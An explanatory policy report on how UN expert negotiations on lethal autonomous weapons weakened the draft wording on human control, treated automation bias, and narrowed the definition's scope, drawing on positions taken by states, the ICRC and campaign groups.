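The wording on human control weakened as the experts worked towards consensus. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that a draft from November 2024 prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. The prohibition was gone by December 2025, and the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) states instead that such judgement and control "is needed". It lists measures that states "should" take, including limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements, and ensuring that people can deactivate the weapon in time.

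Most of these are limits that people set before the weapon starts looking for targets. The chair had asked states whether the law always requires control during selection and engagement or whether earlier control can be enough, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The draft does not rule out the second answer. Just before the experts adopted their final report in September 2026, Turkey stated for the record that the text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control, a United Nations transcript shows.

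The experts also changed the key phrase to "control and human judgment". According to another United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the new one because it thought the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" attached to both judgment and control. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

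Some of the strongest protections had been removed before that. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objected that the July draft no longer restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers but not once it returns to carrying civilians, and the weapon may not detect the change. The ICRC also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Its restriction on targets would reduce the judgement needed during an attack, which is more dependable than asking an operator to exercise that judgement in seconds.

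The December 2025 draft addresses automation bias in one clause, which says states should take measures "to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The draft also recommends understandable interfaces and training in what a system can and can't do. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, calls automation bias a threat to meaningful human control. A state could follow the clause by giving operators a one-hour lecture, because it includes no requirement to measure how often operators accept wrong advice. When the chair summarised the final report in September, he mentioned measures to reduce risk but didn't name automation bias.

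The UN text therefore does not require an informed decision about each engagement, or even a recorded approval. A weapon could comply by staying within limits that a person set hours earlier.

Its scope also leaves out some of the people most exposed to automation bias. The chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on what its designers intended. A missile battery with an automatic mode would therefore seem to fall under it even while a crew approves every shot, so the clause on automation bias could help that crew. Software that only recommends targets falls outside the definition because it doesn't engage anything, so the clause would not apply to an intelligence officer who spends the day approving names from a list.
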